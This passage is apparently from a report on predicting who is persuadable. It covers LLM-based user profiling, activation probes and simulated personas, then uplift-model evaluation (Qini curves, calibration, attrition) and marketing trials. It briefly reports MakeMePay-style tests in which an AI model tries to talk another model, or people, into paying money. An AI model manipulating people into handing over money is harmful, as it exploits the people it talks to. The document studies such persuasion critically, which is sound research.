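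*A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) suggests that the scale could also indicate who is likely to fall for fraud, since fraudsters use the same principles. That is a reasonable guess, but similar tactics are not evidence that people with high scores are tricked more often.

### Predicting from what people have written

Few people fill in questionnaires for a company, but many leave years of writing online. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The dataset has 1,676 posts by 1,326 users, each with at least 15 earlier posts or comments.

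In their system, one language model reads the new post and writes a search query about its author, such as whether the author values individual freedom over collective benefit. The system uses the query to retrieve some of the author's old posts, and a second model summarises them in a short profile. A third model reads the profile, the new post and a comment, and predicts whether the comment will win a delta. The researchers trained the first two models to favour the queries and profiles that led to the best predictions.

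Only about 7% of comments in the test data won a delta, so a system that always predicted failure would be right 93% of the time. Park and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a system finds most of the successful comments with few false alarms. With Llama-3.3-70B, adding profiles raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47. But the AUC, which is the chance that a successful comment gets a higher score than an unsuccessful one, rose only from 0.65 to 0.68, and with GPT-4o mini it fell slightly. Much of the gain in F1 probably came from the model predicting success at a better rate, not from ranking comments better. Most of the system's predictive ability came from the post and the comment rather than from information about the author.

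The profiles also seem to capture less about the person than their name suggests. When the researchers ranked each user's old posts by how much they helped prediction, the top fives for two models typically had only one or two posts in common, and the overall rankings were almost unrelated. The rankings should have been more similar if the profiles described a stable fact about what persuades someone. Giving Llama-3.3-70B the user's latest 500 posts and comments without a summary lowered F1 to 0.26, which was worse than giving it no history.

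Even a system with a perfect score on this task would not identify persuadable people, because every poster in the data had changed their mind. Park and colleagues kept only posts that had received both a successful and an unsuccessful comment. The system predicts which comment will persuade the poster. That is closer to message matching than to choosing whom to contact.

A company that runs a chatbot could also examine the model's activations during a conversation. Activations are the long lists of numbers into which a language model turns text, and a probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from them using very little compute. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained probes on roughly 100 AI-written conversations for each category, such as persuaded or not persuaded, then tested the probes on conversations in which one person asked another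 to donate to charity.

The persuasion probe was most accurate around turns 8 to 12 of a typical 20-turn conversation, when people usually said whether they would donate. It performed poorly on the small talk before that. In a separate set of conversations between AI agents, it reached a perfect AUC on the second-to-last turn, close to the decision. So the probe mostly detects a decision the person is already stating. In one conversation that ended in a refusal, its estimate of persuasion rose again when the two people wished each other a nice day.

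Jaipersaud and colleagues did find a possible early sign that a person would not donate. Probe readings of low agreeableness or high neuroticism at turns 3 to 5 picked out many people who would not donate. But the researchers had taken these signs from example conversations, and in one of them the person was already refusing at that point. The opposite readings did not pick out people who would donate. No method consistently came closest to the participants' recorded personality scores.

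### Simulated people

A language model can also simulate the person receiving a message. Researchers give the model a description of the person or a starting opinion, try a message on it and record the reply. A simulation of a particular individual is often called a "digital twin". Because a simulation can be reset, researchers could run it both with and without the message and observe both outcomes, which is impossible with a real person. This is only useful if the simulation responds as the real person would.

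Several results from 2026 suggest that simulated people are easier to persuade than real people. OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% on MakeMePay, a test in which one model tries to get money out of another. When Fan and colleagues tried the same task on people who had only watched a video about the history of AI, 32.4% agreed to pay. The set-ups differed, and the participants knew that no real money would leave their accounts, which probably made them more willing to pay.

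*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested simulated people with a persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. On average, ordinary language-model personas changed their beliefs more in response to this repetition than to real arguments from GPT-5. On internet censorship, one persona hardly moved in response to GPT-5 but moved 89 points on a 100-point scale in response to the repeated sentence. Among six persuaders, the repeated sentence ranked first with one type of persona and second with another, ahead of most of the leading AI models. These personas would therefore have been a poor guide for choosing a message.

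Moore and colleagues also built a simulation that stores a probability for each of several related beliefs and updates them after every argument. It changed its probabilities less for the persuader that repeated a sentence than for those that made real arguments, and it ranked that persuader last. But it predicted individuals hardly better than the ordinary personas did. For 76 people who discussed one claim, its average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.145 for the personas and 0.151 for predictions based on the answers of another real person with similar starting beliefs. The simulations therefore captured little about individuals beyond their starting beliefs.

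Models can be too hard to persuade as well as too easy. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, in which one reply had changed the poster's view and the other had not. Told to answer as the poster, the models were right 54 to 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Four accepted too many arguments, three rejected too many, and one made both errors about equally often. The test was hard because the models knew nothing about the posters beyond the post itself. The models also agreed with one another more than with the humans, so averaging their answers would not remove the errors they share.

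The wording of the instructions affected the predictions more than the choice of model did. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite predicted a change of view for about 80% of the replies when Chen and colleagues asked it to play the poster, and about 20% when they asked it to judge as an outside observer. The true figure was 50%. A company could make the same simulated population look easy or hard to persuade by rewriting one instruction.

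*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers more encouraging evidence for simulation. Five people described themselves and then debated with a persuader model, while simulated versions of them debated with the same model. An AI judge scored the persuader's effect at 4.94 out of 9 on the real people and 4.77 on the simulated ones, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.45. However, this evidence comes from only 50 human conversations. Han and colleagues also found that persuaders did 18% better when they could read the simulated person's profile. The persuader was reading the same profile that the simulation was built to follow, so the gain may not carry over to real people.

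*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that a simulation can also match the average and still be useless for ranking people. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found that simulated people's answers to a survey about trust in health care clustered around the middle of the scale and showed much less distrust than real people's. A health service that tested a vaccination message on these simulated people would learn too little about the distrustful patients it most needed to understand.

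### Why predicting change is not enough

Even with real people, a before-and-after comparison can make a useless message look persuasive. Suppose 900 people have no settled view on free trade and, when asked to rate their support from 0 to 10, pick 4, 5 or 6 at random. Researchers show an argument against free trade to the 300 who answer 6 and an argument for it to the 300 who answer 4. The arguments have no effect, so everyone picks 4, 5 or 6 at random again. In each group, about 200 of the 300 will move towards the argument they read, and nobody will move away from it. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low answer to be followed by a more ordinary one.

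Real opinions are steadier than this, but Nai and colleagues used the same design, showing each person a counterargument to their first answer. About 43% of people moved towards the counterargument and 8 to 9% moved away. No group answered twice without reading an argument, so it is unclear how many of the 43% moved because of it. The researchers also left out the people who moved away, which removed chance movements away from the counterargument but kept those towards it.

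This can produce a false link between a trait and persuadability. If careful people give the same answer twice and careless people do not, a test of carefulness would seem to predict resistance to a message that persuaded nobody. That could partly explain why conscientious people and people with a high need for cognition seemed harder to persuade.

Without a control group, an estimate can even rank users in the wrong order. Among participants whose first answer was correct, Jones and colleagues estimated that the chatbot would talk 82% of those who were 50% confident into the wrong answer, but only 60% of those who were 90% confident. These figures alone don't show which group the chatbot affected more, because each question had only two possible answers, and someone who is guessing might choose the other one next time without any advice. If half of the unsure participants and a tenth of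 the confident ones would have switched unprompted, the chatbot's effect would be 32 percentage points on the unsure and 50 on the confident. People who remember their first answer would switch less often than this, so the true effects are unknown.

Opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the message. A news story may change someone's mind during the week of a study, and a ChangeMyView poster may read dozens of comments before crediting one. Moore and colleagues note that people give biased answers when asked directly how much a message changed their view. Asking what they would have thought without the message reduces the bias.

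The problem is smaller when almost nobody would act unprompted. Hardly anyone would offer money to a chatbot that had not asked for it, so the 32.4% who agreed to pay in Fan and colleagues' experiment is probably close to the true effect of asking. To measure changes in opinion, researchers need a comparison group. Moore and colleagues had some participants discuss an unrelated question, such as whether dogs are better than cats, and then rate the original claim again. Ratings changed significantly more among people who had discussed the claim itself. To find out who is persuadable, researchers would have to make that comparison separately for different groups of people, which is the kind of trial uplift models need.

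Questionnaires and profiles can still improve such a trial. Analysts can include them among the features recorded before the message, and datasets such as *Talk2AI* (2026) already link personality profiles to repeated conversations with AI. Even a profile that doesn't predict the size of the effect can reduce the number of participants needed if it predicts their final answers, as the earlier survey did in the Miami canvassing trial.

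## Checking whether the scores are right

A company can check persuadability scores by running a randomised trial and comparing groups. If the scores are right, the gap in sign-up rates between people who got the message and people who didn't should be bigger among high scorers than among low scorers. The company can't check one person's score by waiting to see whether they sign up, as it could with a forecast of sign-ups, because it can't see what the same person would do both with and without the message.

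As with honest splitting, the people in this test must be new to the model, or chance patterns will make it look accurate. Analysts therefore finalize the scores first, then test them on a second trial or on a random part of the original trial set aside at the start.

### The Qini curve

Suppose the login company has scored groups A, B and C correctly, at 8, 1 and −2 points, and tests the scores in a second trial. To draw a Qini curve, the analyst sorts everyone in the trial by score, highest first. The top third is group A, where the trial again shows an effect of 8 points. Out of every 100 users, 33.3 are in this third, and 8% of 33.3 is 2.67 extra sign-ups. Group B adds 0.33, which brings the total to 3.00. Group C then takes away 0.67, and the curve ends at 2.33, the gain from contacting everyone. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing whom to contact:

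| Share of users contacted | Highest scores first | At random | Most likely to sign up first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.67 | 0.78 | −0.67 |
| Two thirds | 3.00 | 1.56 | −0.33 |
| Everyone | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The Qini coefficient is the area between the curve and the straight line for random choice. Here it is 1.11, which means that choosing users by score brings 1.11 more sign-ups per 100 users than choosing at random, averaged over all campaign sizes. Ranking users by how likely they are to sign up gives −1.11.

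The name "Qini" is a play on the Gini coefficient of income inequality. Surry and Radcliffe's *Quality measures for uplift models* describes two versions of the coefficient. Each divides the area by that of a different ideal ranking, and one of these ideals may be unattainable even with perfect information. Two companies' coefficients are therefore comparable only if both used the same version.

Real Qini curves are noisy. If the second trial has 30,000 people, each tenth of the ranking contains 3,000. At a sign-up rate of about 30%, the measured effect in a tenth could be off by more than 3 points either way, while the average effect is only 2.33 points. Surry and Radcliffe report many practical cases in which no tenth differed clearly from the average, so they had to compare fifths or thirds instead.

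Bokelmann and Lessmann (2022), in *Improving uplift model evaluation on RCT data*, recommend first adjusting each person's outcome for the outcome predicted from their features, which can cut the test data needed by about 10%. *We Have It Covered* (2025) uses repeated resampling to put a margin of error on comparisons between models, since one model's curve may be higher than another's only by chance.

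### Giving more weight to the top of the list

A company that plans to contact only a few people needs to know how good the top of its list is. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, start from the difference between the average effect among the top-scoring share u of people and the average effect among everyone:

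TOC(u) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | top share u] − E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

For the top third of the login users, this difference is 8 − 2.33 = 5.67 points, and for the top two-thirds it is 4.5 − 2.33 = 2.17 points. The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average of these differences over all values of u. Weighting each difference by u gives the Qini coefficient, while weighting them equally gives the AUTOC, which depends much more on the people at the very top.

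The choice of weights can decide whether an uplift model seems worth building. Yadlowsky and colleagues took two samples of 320,000 people from the Criteo advertising data, one for fitting models and one for testing them. They compared a causal forest with a simpler model that ranked people by how likely they were to visit the website without seeing an advertisement. Both rankings were better than chance. The causal forest's AUTOC was 25% higher, but the Qini coefficients were almost identical because its advantage disappeared once more than about a tenth of people saw the advertisement. Ranking people by how likely they are to act worked nearly as well as an uplift model here, but it would work very badly for the login message. A company can find out whether the simpler ranking is good enough only by testing both.

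### Calibration

A ranking can be perfect even if the scores are badly wrong. Suppose the model gave groups A, B and C scores of 20, 6 and −5 points. The order is right, so the Qini curve is the same as before. But a company that contacts everyone above the break-even score of 5 points would now write to group B, spending 50p a person for an average return of 10p.

Scores are calibrated if the average effect on people who share a score equals that score. To check this, an analyst divides the people in a fresh trial into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the measured effect. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, explain that models which fit chance patterns usually predict effects that are too extreme. People with very high scores respond less than predicted, and people with very low scores are put off less than predicted.

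Squaring the gap in each band and taking the average overstates the error, because it also squares the noise. In one of Xu and Yadlowsky's simulations, with 500 people and perfectly calibrated scores, this calculation gave an average error of 0.22. Their corrected version gave about −0.01, close to the true value of zero.

They then tested two models of the effect of advertising on conversions, using ten score bands and 320,000 people from the Criteo data. Advertising raised the conversion rate by 0.12 percentage points on average. A single-model learner had a typical error of about 0.2 points, larger than the average effect. The causal forest had no detectable error, but its error could still have been 0.09 points, three-quarters of the average effect. An error of that size might be acceptable for choosing an audience, but not for deciding what advertising to each person is worth.

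Xu and Yadlowsky recommend deciding beforehand how large a calibration error would be tolerable, then checking whether the data rule out a larger one. They advise against testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated, because a small trial would find no significant error in almost any model.

Calibration alone is not enough either, because a model can be well calibrated while giving everyone the same score, as *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023) points out. If the login company gave every user a score of 2.33 points, the scores would pass the test but wouldn't help the company decide whom to contact.

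### Testing whether people differ at all

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, developed a test that works with any kind of model. The analyst splits a trial in two at random, fits the model on one half, and uses it to score the people in the other half. There the analyst fits the regression

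outcome = baseline + β₁(W − e) + β₂(W − e)(S − mean of S),

where S is a person's score, W is 1 if they got the message, e is the probability of getting it, and the baseline is a prediction from their features. β₁ estimates the average treatment effect. β₂ estimates how much the real effect rises when the score rises by one point.

β₂ is 1 if the scores are perfect, and 0 if they are pure noise or everyone responds equally. For the exaggerated scores of 20, 6 and −5, it is about 0.4, so two people whose scores differ by 10 points differ by about 4 points in their expected response. If β₂ is clearly above zero, the effect varies between people and the scores capture some of that variation.

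A β₂ close to zero is harder to interpret, because the message may affect everyone equally or the model may have missed the differences. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that machine learning can miss real differences when a trial has many features and few people. A failed test is a good reason not to use the scores, but it does not prove that everyone is equally persuadable.

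The result also depends on how the data are split, and a researcher could keep splitting until a good result appeared. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over many random splits and report the median estimate. They also double the median p-value to allow for the extra uncertainty.

The same method gives the average effect in each score group and the typical features of the most and least affected people. The group averages must come from the outcomes in the second half of the data, not from the model's predictions. In a simulation with 1,000 people and no effect on anyone, averaging the predictions within each group falsely showed large differences between groups.

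### Picking winners from noise

Suppose a company tries a message on twenty groups of customers. The true effect is 2 points in every group, and the trial measures each one with a standard error of 2 points. On average, the highest of the twenty estimates will be about 5.7 points and the lowest about −1.7. The highest is almost three standard errors above zero, so it would look convincing on its own. The company might wrongly conclude that it had found one group of persuadables and another of sleeping dogs.

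Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a form of regression to the mean. In a new trial, both the best and the worst groups should show about 2 points.

The curse is weaker if the groups really differ. If the true effects also had a standard deviation of 2 points, half the variation in the measured effects would be real and β₂ would be about 0.5. The best estimate for a group that measured 6 points would then be 4 points, halfway back to the average.

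Small groups are the most likely to produce false winners because chance affects them most. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, criticise an early method for building decision trees because it ignored group size and so favoured small groups with high measured effects. False losers are common too. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) describes simulations in which the treatment affected everyone equally. In small and even medium-sized samples, models still predicted that it would harm some people.

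Choosing between models has the same problem. If an analyst tests thirty models on one set of data and reports the best, its Qini coefficient will be too high. Rößler and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of most methods varies a great deal even between random portions of the same dataset, so a model can easily score best by luck. Yadlowsky and colleagues chose one of their models' settings using their test data, but they considered the resulting bias negligible because there were only 12 options and 320,000 people. With more options and fewer people, the analyst should keep a third set of data for the final test.

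### When the message changes who answers

A company can record every sign-up, but it usually has to survey people to find out whether a message changed their opinions. If the message affects who replies, the respondents who received it are no longer comparable to those who didn't. Researchers call this differential attrition.

*Unresponsive and Unpersuaded* (Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers, 2016) analyses a trial that a liberal organisation ran in Wisconsin in October 2008. The organisation used a model of how people would vote to pick 56,000 people it considered persuadable. It assigned a random half of them to a visit from a canvasser who argued for Barack Obama, and also tested phone calls and letters. A survey firm then tried to phone all 56,000, and 12,442 answered its question about the candidates.

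The visits changed the mix of people in the survey, but this didn't show in the overall response rate, which was 22.2% both among people assigned a visit and among the rest. Canvassing reduced the response rate by 3.9 percentage points among people who had not voted in any election since 2000 and raised it by 2.9 points among people who had voted in exactly four.

Bailey and colleagues could show how much this mattered because official records list who voted. Across all 56,000 people, canvassing had no detectable effect on turnout, but among those who answered the survey, it seemed to raise turnout by 1.5 percentage points. An analyst with only the survey would have wrongly concluded that canvassing raised turnout.

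No official record shows whom people voted for, so any estimate of canvassing's effect on support for Obama depends on assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Bailey and colleagues tried several methods, and all of them suggested that canvassing reduced his support by an average of 1.5 to 1.9 points among the people the organisation had labelled persuadable. Some of the margins of error included zero, so the backlash is uncertain, but every method ruled out a gain of more than half a point.

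Differential attrition can also produce high persuadability scores when nobody has been persuaded. Suppose a group is evenly split between supporters and opponents of a candidate, and canvassing changes nobody's mind. Without a visit, 40 supporters and 40 opponents answer the survey, so support is 50%. With a visit, 10 of the opponents are annoyed and hang up, so support among the remaining 70 people is 57%. A model fitted to these answers would give the group a score of 7 points, and the campaign would then send more canvassers to a group where visits had only annoyed people.

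Analysts should compare response rates within groups as well as overall, and choose the groups beforehand to avoid finding a difference by luck. They should also check that the respondents who got the message resemble those who did not. In Wisconsin, people assigned a visit closely resembled the others in the full sample, but survey respondents assigned a visit did not closely resemble the other respondents.

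If the response rates differ, no statistical method can fix the problem without assumptions that the trial cannot support. Bailey and colleagues recommend preventing it, for example by interviewing people before the trial starts. The login company could make a similar mistake if its message led some users to close their accounts and the analyst then deleted closed accounts from the data.

### New messages, later months and effects that fade

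Even a score that passes every test describes the response to one message, in one population, at one time. Suppose the company replaces its warning about stolen accounts with a promise of convenience, and the new message raises sign-up by 3 points in group A, 1 in B and 9 in C. Contacting the top third by the old scores would then bring 1.00 extra sign-ups per 100 users, fewer than the 1.44 from contacting a random third.

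A score can also go out of date because the company used it. Once everyone in group A has seen the warning, most of the users it could persuade have signed up. The users who remain have the same recorded features and would get the same high score, but the warning did not persuade most of them.

Yadlowsky and colleagues tested whether rankings carry over between two medical trials of intensive blood-pressure treatment. One trial enrolled people with type 2 diabetes, and the other enrolled people without diabetes who were at high risk of heart disease. The researchers fitted three models on each trial and tested them on the other, along with two standard calculators of heart risk. None of the ten results was distinguishable from zero. The benefit may not have varied much in either trial, or the trials may have been too small to reveal the variation, so the results do not show that good rankings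 failed to transfer. But a hospital would have had no evidence for using any of these rankings to decide whom to treat.

The most reliable check is to run a small random experiment inside every campaign. The company randomly leaves some high scorers uncontacted and contacts some low scorers, then redraws the Qini curve. If it contacts only high scorers, it can't find out whether low scorers have begun to respond.

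An effect may also fade before it matters. The Wisconsin survey took place about two weeks before the election, so even a clear change in opinion might not have lasted until people voted. With the login message, some of the extra sign-ups in the first week may come from users who would have signed up a month later anyway. Group A's effect might then fall from 8 points to 2 as the users who did not see the message catch up. The effect can fade faster in some groups than in others, so a ranking based on the first week may be wrong by the third month. To find out, the company has to withhold the message from the comparison group and keep measuring both groups until the date that matters.

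### A good ranking is not a verdict on one person

A company can use a good ranking to choose an audience and calibrated scores to set its budget. But even a perfectly calibrated score is usually not enough to label one named user as persuadable.

Group A's score of 8 points is correct, but only 8 to 12% of its members are persuadables. An employee who looked up a group A user and concluded that the message would change their behaviour would be wrong at least 88% of the time. The message would still be well worth sending to the whole group. A correct score gives only the minimum share of persuadables in a group, so it would justify labelling each member persuadable only if it were close to 100 points.

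This difference matters most when the score affects how a company treats someone. A wasted login message costs the company 50p. If a bank blocked a customer's payments because a model had wrongly marked her as easily persuaded, the mistake would harm her and she would have no way to disprove the label.

### What an auditor should ask to see

- The trial's design, including how the company assigned the message, and evidence that it fixed the scores before testing them.
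- A Qini curve with margins of error, next to the results of choosing at random and of ranking by likelihood of acting, with the planned size of the campaign marked on it.
- The average score and the measured effect in each score band, and the largest calibration error that the data cannot rule out.
- The value of β₂ over many random splits, and a count of all the models, outcomes and groups that the analysts tried.
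- Response and drop-out rates with and without the message, for each score band.
- The date of the latest test, the exact message and population it covered, and how long the company went on measuring the outcome.
- Every decision about a single person that depends on the score, and how that person can challenge it.

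## What uplift targeting has gained in marketing

Marketers have used uplift models since the 1990s, but companies seldom publish their results. Most of the public evidence comes from academics who each worked with a single company. The gains they report are usually estimates of what the company would have earned by choosing customers better, not actual earnings.

A randomised trial can test a rule for choosing customers before anyone has used the rule. Suppose the login company wants to know what would happen if it sent its message only to group A. In its trial, half of group A happened to get the message and half of groups B and C happened not to, which is how the rule would have treated them. Their sign-up rates were 12%, 29% and 52%, so the rule would give an average of 31.0%. Messaging everyone gives 30.7%, and messaging nobody gives 28.3%. In general, the average outcome under a rule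 is

E[πWY/e + (1 − π)(1 − W)Y/(1 − e)],

where π is 1 for people the rule would contact and 0 for everyone else. Analysts can compare any number of rules on one trial in this way, but the answers apply only to the population and period of that trial.

### Customers who might leave

To keep customers, companies often predict who is likely to leave and make those people an offer. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, questioned this practice using two randomised trials. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal notices, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up. Ascarza used the results to predict how each customer would respond, then compared contacting the most responsive customers with contacting those most likely to leave.

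The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award* reports that Ascarza's rule, which chooses customers to contact by their expected response, lowered the proportion who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points compared with choosing them by their risk of leaving. These figures come from applying the two rules to trial data, and neither company had run a campaign using Ascarza's rule. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

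A retention offer can backfire by prompting customers to think about leaving. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* describes a trial in which a phone company recommended cheaper plans to some of its customers. In the next three months 10% of them left, compared with 6% of those who got no recommendation. The researchers found support for two explanations, that the recommendation made customers less reluctant to switch and that it drew their attention to how they had been using their phones.

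Stochastic Solutions, which sells uplift modelling, claims more broadly that attempts to retain customers have repeatedly provoked some of them to leave, because often only inertia keeps a dissatisfied customer. The phone trial fits this explanation, but one published trial can't show how common the problem is, and the company profits if businesses believe it is widespread.

### Reminding students to renew financial aid

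The same question arises when the sender wants to help. A 2017 trial at three New York community colleges tested reminders to renew federal financial aid applications on 25,167 students. All could get their college's usual emails, and a random half also got extra emails and texts. The extra reminders raised the proportion who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. In a second trial a year later, with 40,638 students, the proportion rose from 38% to 50%.

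Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, estimated what would have happened in 2017 if the colleges had been able to remind only half the students:

| Which half gets the reminders | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without them | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | 50% |
| Highest effect predicted by a causal forest | 68% |
| Highest effect predicted by a simple formula | 75% |

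Reminding the students least likely to apply, who may seem to need it most, worked much worse than reminding students chosen at random. Some had already dropped out, and a text message was too weak to change what they did. Reminders worked better on students who were already close to applying. When the colleges could remind a large share of students, starting with those most likely to apply worked better than choosing them with the causal forest. Nobody could have known before the trial whether it would work better to start with the least likely students or the most likely.

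The simple formula starts from a prediction of how likely each student is to apply without a reminder, and assumes that the reminder multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount:

chance of applying = 1 / (1 + exp(−α − βW)).

Here α depends on the student's features, while β is the same for everyone. If β is 0.25, a reminder raises a 5% chance to 6.3%, a 50% chance to 56.2% and a 90% chance to 92.0%. The formula therefore ranks students with chances near 50% first. It needs only one estimate for the effect, whereas the causal forest has to learn from noisy data how the effect varies between students. In the β₂ test, values between 0.55 and 0.79 across both years showed that the forest had found real differences but exaggerated them.

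The formula could fail badly elsewhere. In the login example, group C has a 52% chance of signing up without the message, so the formula would rank it first, even though the message makes its members less likely to sign up. Athey and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid that combines the formula with the forest's estimates. The hybrid did about as well as the formula on the student data, and in simulations it adapted better when effects varied a lot.

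In practice, the colleges had little reason to withhold the reminders from any student, since they were cheap and showed no sign of discouraging anyone from applying. The estimates would be more useful for finding students who need a different kind of help.

### Catalogues, coupons and data from elsewhere

A catalogue costs money to print and post, so a retailer has more reason to be selective about who receives one. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Optimal Targeting Policy Evaluation* (Hitsch, Misra and Zhang, 2024) uses data from two randomised catalogue mailings, in 2015 and 2016. With every method tested, choosing recipients by estimated effect would have earned more than mailing everyone or nobody. Methods that estimate the effect directly, such as causal forests, would have earned substantially more than methods that predict spending with and without a catalogue and subtract. The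 direct methods also tended to do better on the following year's data.

Singh found the reverse on the Criteo data, where a single model beat the causal forest. One direct method, the transformed outcome, did worse than many of the indirect ones because spending varies far more between customers than a catalogue's effect on it does. In a 2018 version of the paper, choosing customers by predicted spending often beat the indirect methods too, so an uplift model can earn less than the ordinary model it replaces.

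The choice of method can also determine whether targeting makes or loses money. *Optimal Price Targeting* compares methods for deciding which customers should get a coupon. Compared with giving everyone the same coupon, machine-learning methods ranged from a 30.7% loss of profit to a 14.9% gain, while models that pooled information across customers raised profit by 13% to 16.7%. Using purchase histories improved profits a great deal, but using demographic information hardly improved them. How well a model fitted new data did not predict how much profit it would make.

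A retailer looking for new customers has no purchase histories for them and often has to use data from another place or season. In *Targeting Prospective Customers*, Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2020) trained seven targeting methods on data from one large field experiment. They then tested each resulting rule on other people in a second experiment, alongside rules that treated everyone the same. Most of the evidence in this field does not include this kind of test.

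With good training data, methods that modelled how people respond did best. But they lost this advantage when the data matched the new setting poorly, for example because:

- the new people had different features
- people with the same features responded differently
- the retailer had only averages for groups of households.

As Simester and colleagues explain, these methods make better use of good data, so their performance can drop further when the data gets worse. A company that buys a model trained on another company's customers should expect a smaller gain than the seller measured in its tests.

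### 140 campaigns at one phone company

Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026), in *Learning from Many Experiments*, pooled 140 campaigns that a Middle Eastern phone company ran over 96 weeks. The company repeatedly sent text offers to random subsets of its eligible prepaid customers and held the rest back. The data cover about 580,000 customers, each of whom took part in 28 of these weekly trials on average. The researchers set aside one observation for each customer who had at least six, and used these to compare three policies:

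| Policy | Share of eligible customers contacted | Average top-ups over the next 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 79.5% | $91.60 |
| Random choice | 49.5% | $91.77 |
| Everyone with a positive predicted effect | 49.5% | $92.61 |

The model would have raised revenue by 1.1% with far fewer texts. Cutting texts at random would not have lowered revenue, so the texts dropped that way were, on average, bringing in no extra revenue. These figures do not subtract the cost of the free credit and bonuses, which Ebbes and colleagues could not observe, so the effect on profit might be quite different.

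The model was good enough for ranking customers but not for predicting how much more each would spend because of a text. Its β₂ was 0.12, so if the model predicted that a text would bring in $10 more from one customer than from another, the real difference averaged about $1.20.

About 83% of the improvement came from differences between customers that their recorded features could not explain. The model learned these differences from how each customer responded over many weeks with and without a text. This partly avoids Holland's problem, because the company could compare the same customer's responses at different times. The comparison works only if people's responsiveness is fairly stable. In this case, responsiveness fell with repeated texts and took more than eight weeks without a text to return to near its original level.

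The gain also depended on the type of campaign. It was 3.9% for texts meant to reactivate dormant customers and 2.5% for texts promoting additional services, but almost nothing for mainly informational ones. The gain was 10.8% in the third of campaigns with the largest control groups, while in the third with the smallest, the model's policy did 2.6% worse than the company's. Ebbes and colleagues suggest that the model learned too little when the company contacted nearly everyone. That is probably part of the reason, but the average share contacted ranged only from 75% to 82%, so other differences between the campaigns may also matter.

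### The public datasets

Most companies keep their trial data private, so researchers test new uplift methods on the same few public datasets. The consultant Kevin Hillstrom published one of these datasets in 2008, with records of 64,000 customers of an online retailer. A random third got an email about men's merchandise, a third got one about women's, and the rest got none. Over the next two weeks, 18.3% of those who got the men's email visited the website, compared with 15.1% of those who got the women's email and 10.6% of those who got no email.

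The emails clearly increased visits, but only 578 of the 64,000 customers bought anything, too few to work out reliably which customers bought because of an email. Emails also cost almost nothing to send, so a retailer would gain little by leaving some customers out unless the emails put those customers off.

The Criteo dataset is large enough to detect smaller differences, but advertising raised the proportion of people who visited the site by only about 1 percentage point. Advertising only to the top fifth in Singh's ranking would bring about 0.8 extra visitors per 100 people in the whole population, compared with 0.2 from a random fifth. The simpler ranking would probably achieve most of that gain without an uplift model, given how well it did in Yadlowsky and colleagues' comparison.

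Criteo sampled the records unevenly before publishing them, to stop outsiders from working out how effective its advertising was. The data are therefore useful for comparing methods, but not for estimating how much money uplift targeting makes an advertiser.

### Adverts fitted to personality

The best-known claim about targeted persuasion comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reported that matching adverts to people's personalities produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. Facebook did not let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the researchers used the pages people had "liked" as a proxy. In a database of users who had taken a personality test, those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted and those who liked "Stargate" introverted.

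The largest campaign showed adverts for a British beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women. Some adverts were meant to appeal to extraverts and others to introverts, and each kind was shown to both groups. Adverts that matched the women's personality led to 238 purchases among 1.58 million women, and mismatched ones led to 152 among 1.55 million, or about 15 purchases per 100,000 women compared with 10. The relative difference is large, but it is only 5 extra purchases per 100,000 women. Matching made no difference to clicks.

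In a campaign for a crossword app, adverts matched to people's openness to experience led to 31% more installations than mismatched ones. The benefit came from people who scored low on openness, of whom 0.96% installed the app after a matched advert and 0.41% after a mismatched one. Among those who scored high, the mismatched advert did slightly better, at 0.53% against 0.48%, but that difference could easily be chance. In a campaign for a puzzle game, a largely introverted audience saw either the company's usual advert or a calmer one. The calmer one led to 15% more installations. None of the campaigns had a group who saw no advert, so the results can't show who was persuadable.

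In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the researchers had not randomly assigned people to adverts. Facebook's system selects which members of an audience see an advert, giving preference to those with a higher predicted chance of responding. Suppose frequent beauty shoppers buy at a rate of 0.05% and other women at 0.01%, whichever advert they see. If a quarter of the extraverts who see the matched advert are frequent shoppers, but only a tenth of those who see the mismatched one are, their purchase rates will be 0.020% and 0.014%. Matching would then seem to raise purchases by 43% although it had no effect.

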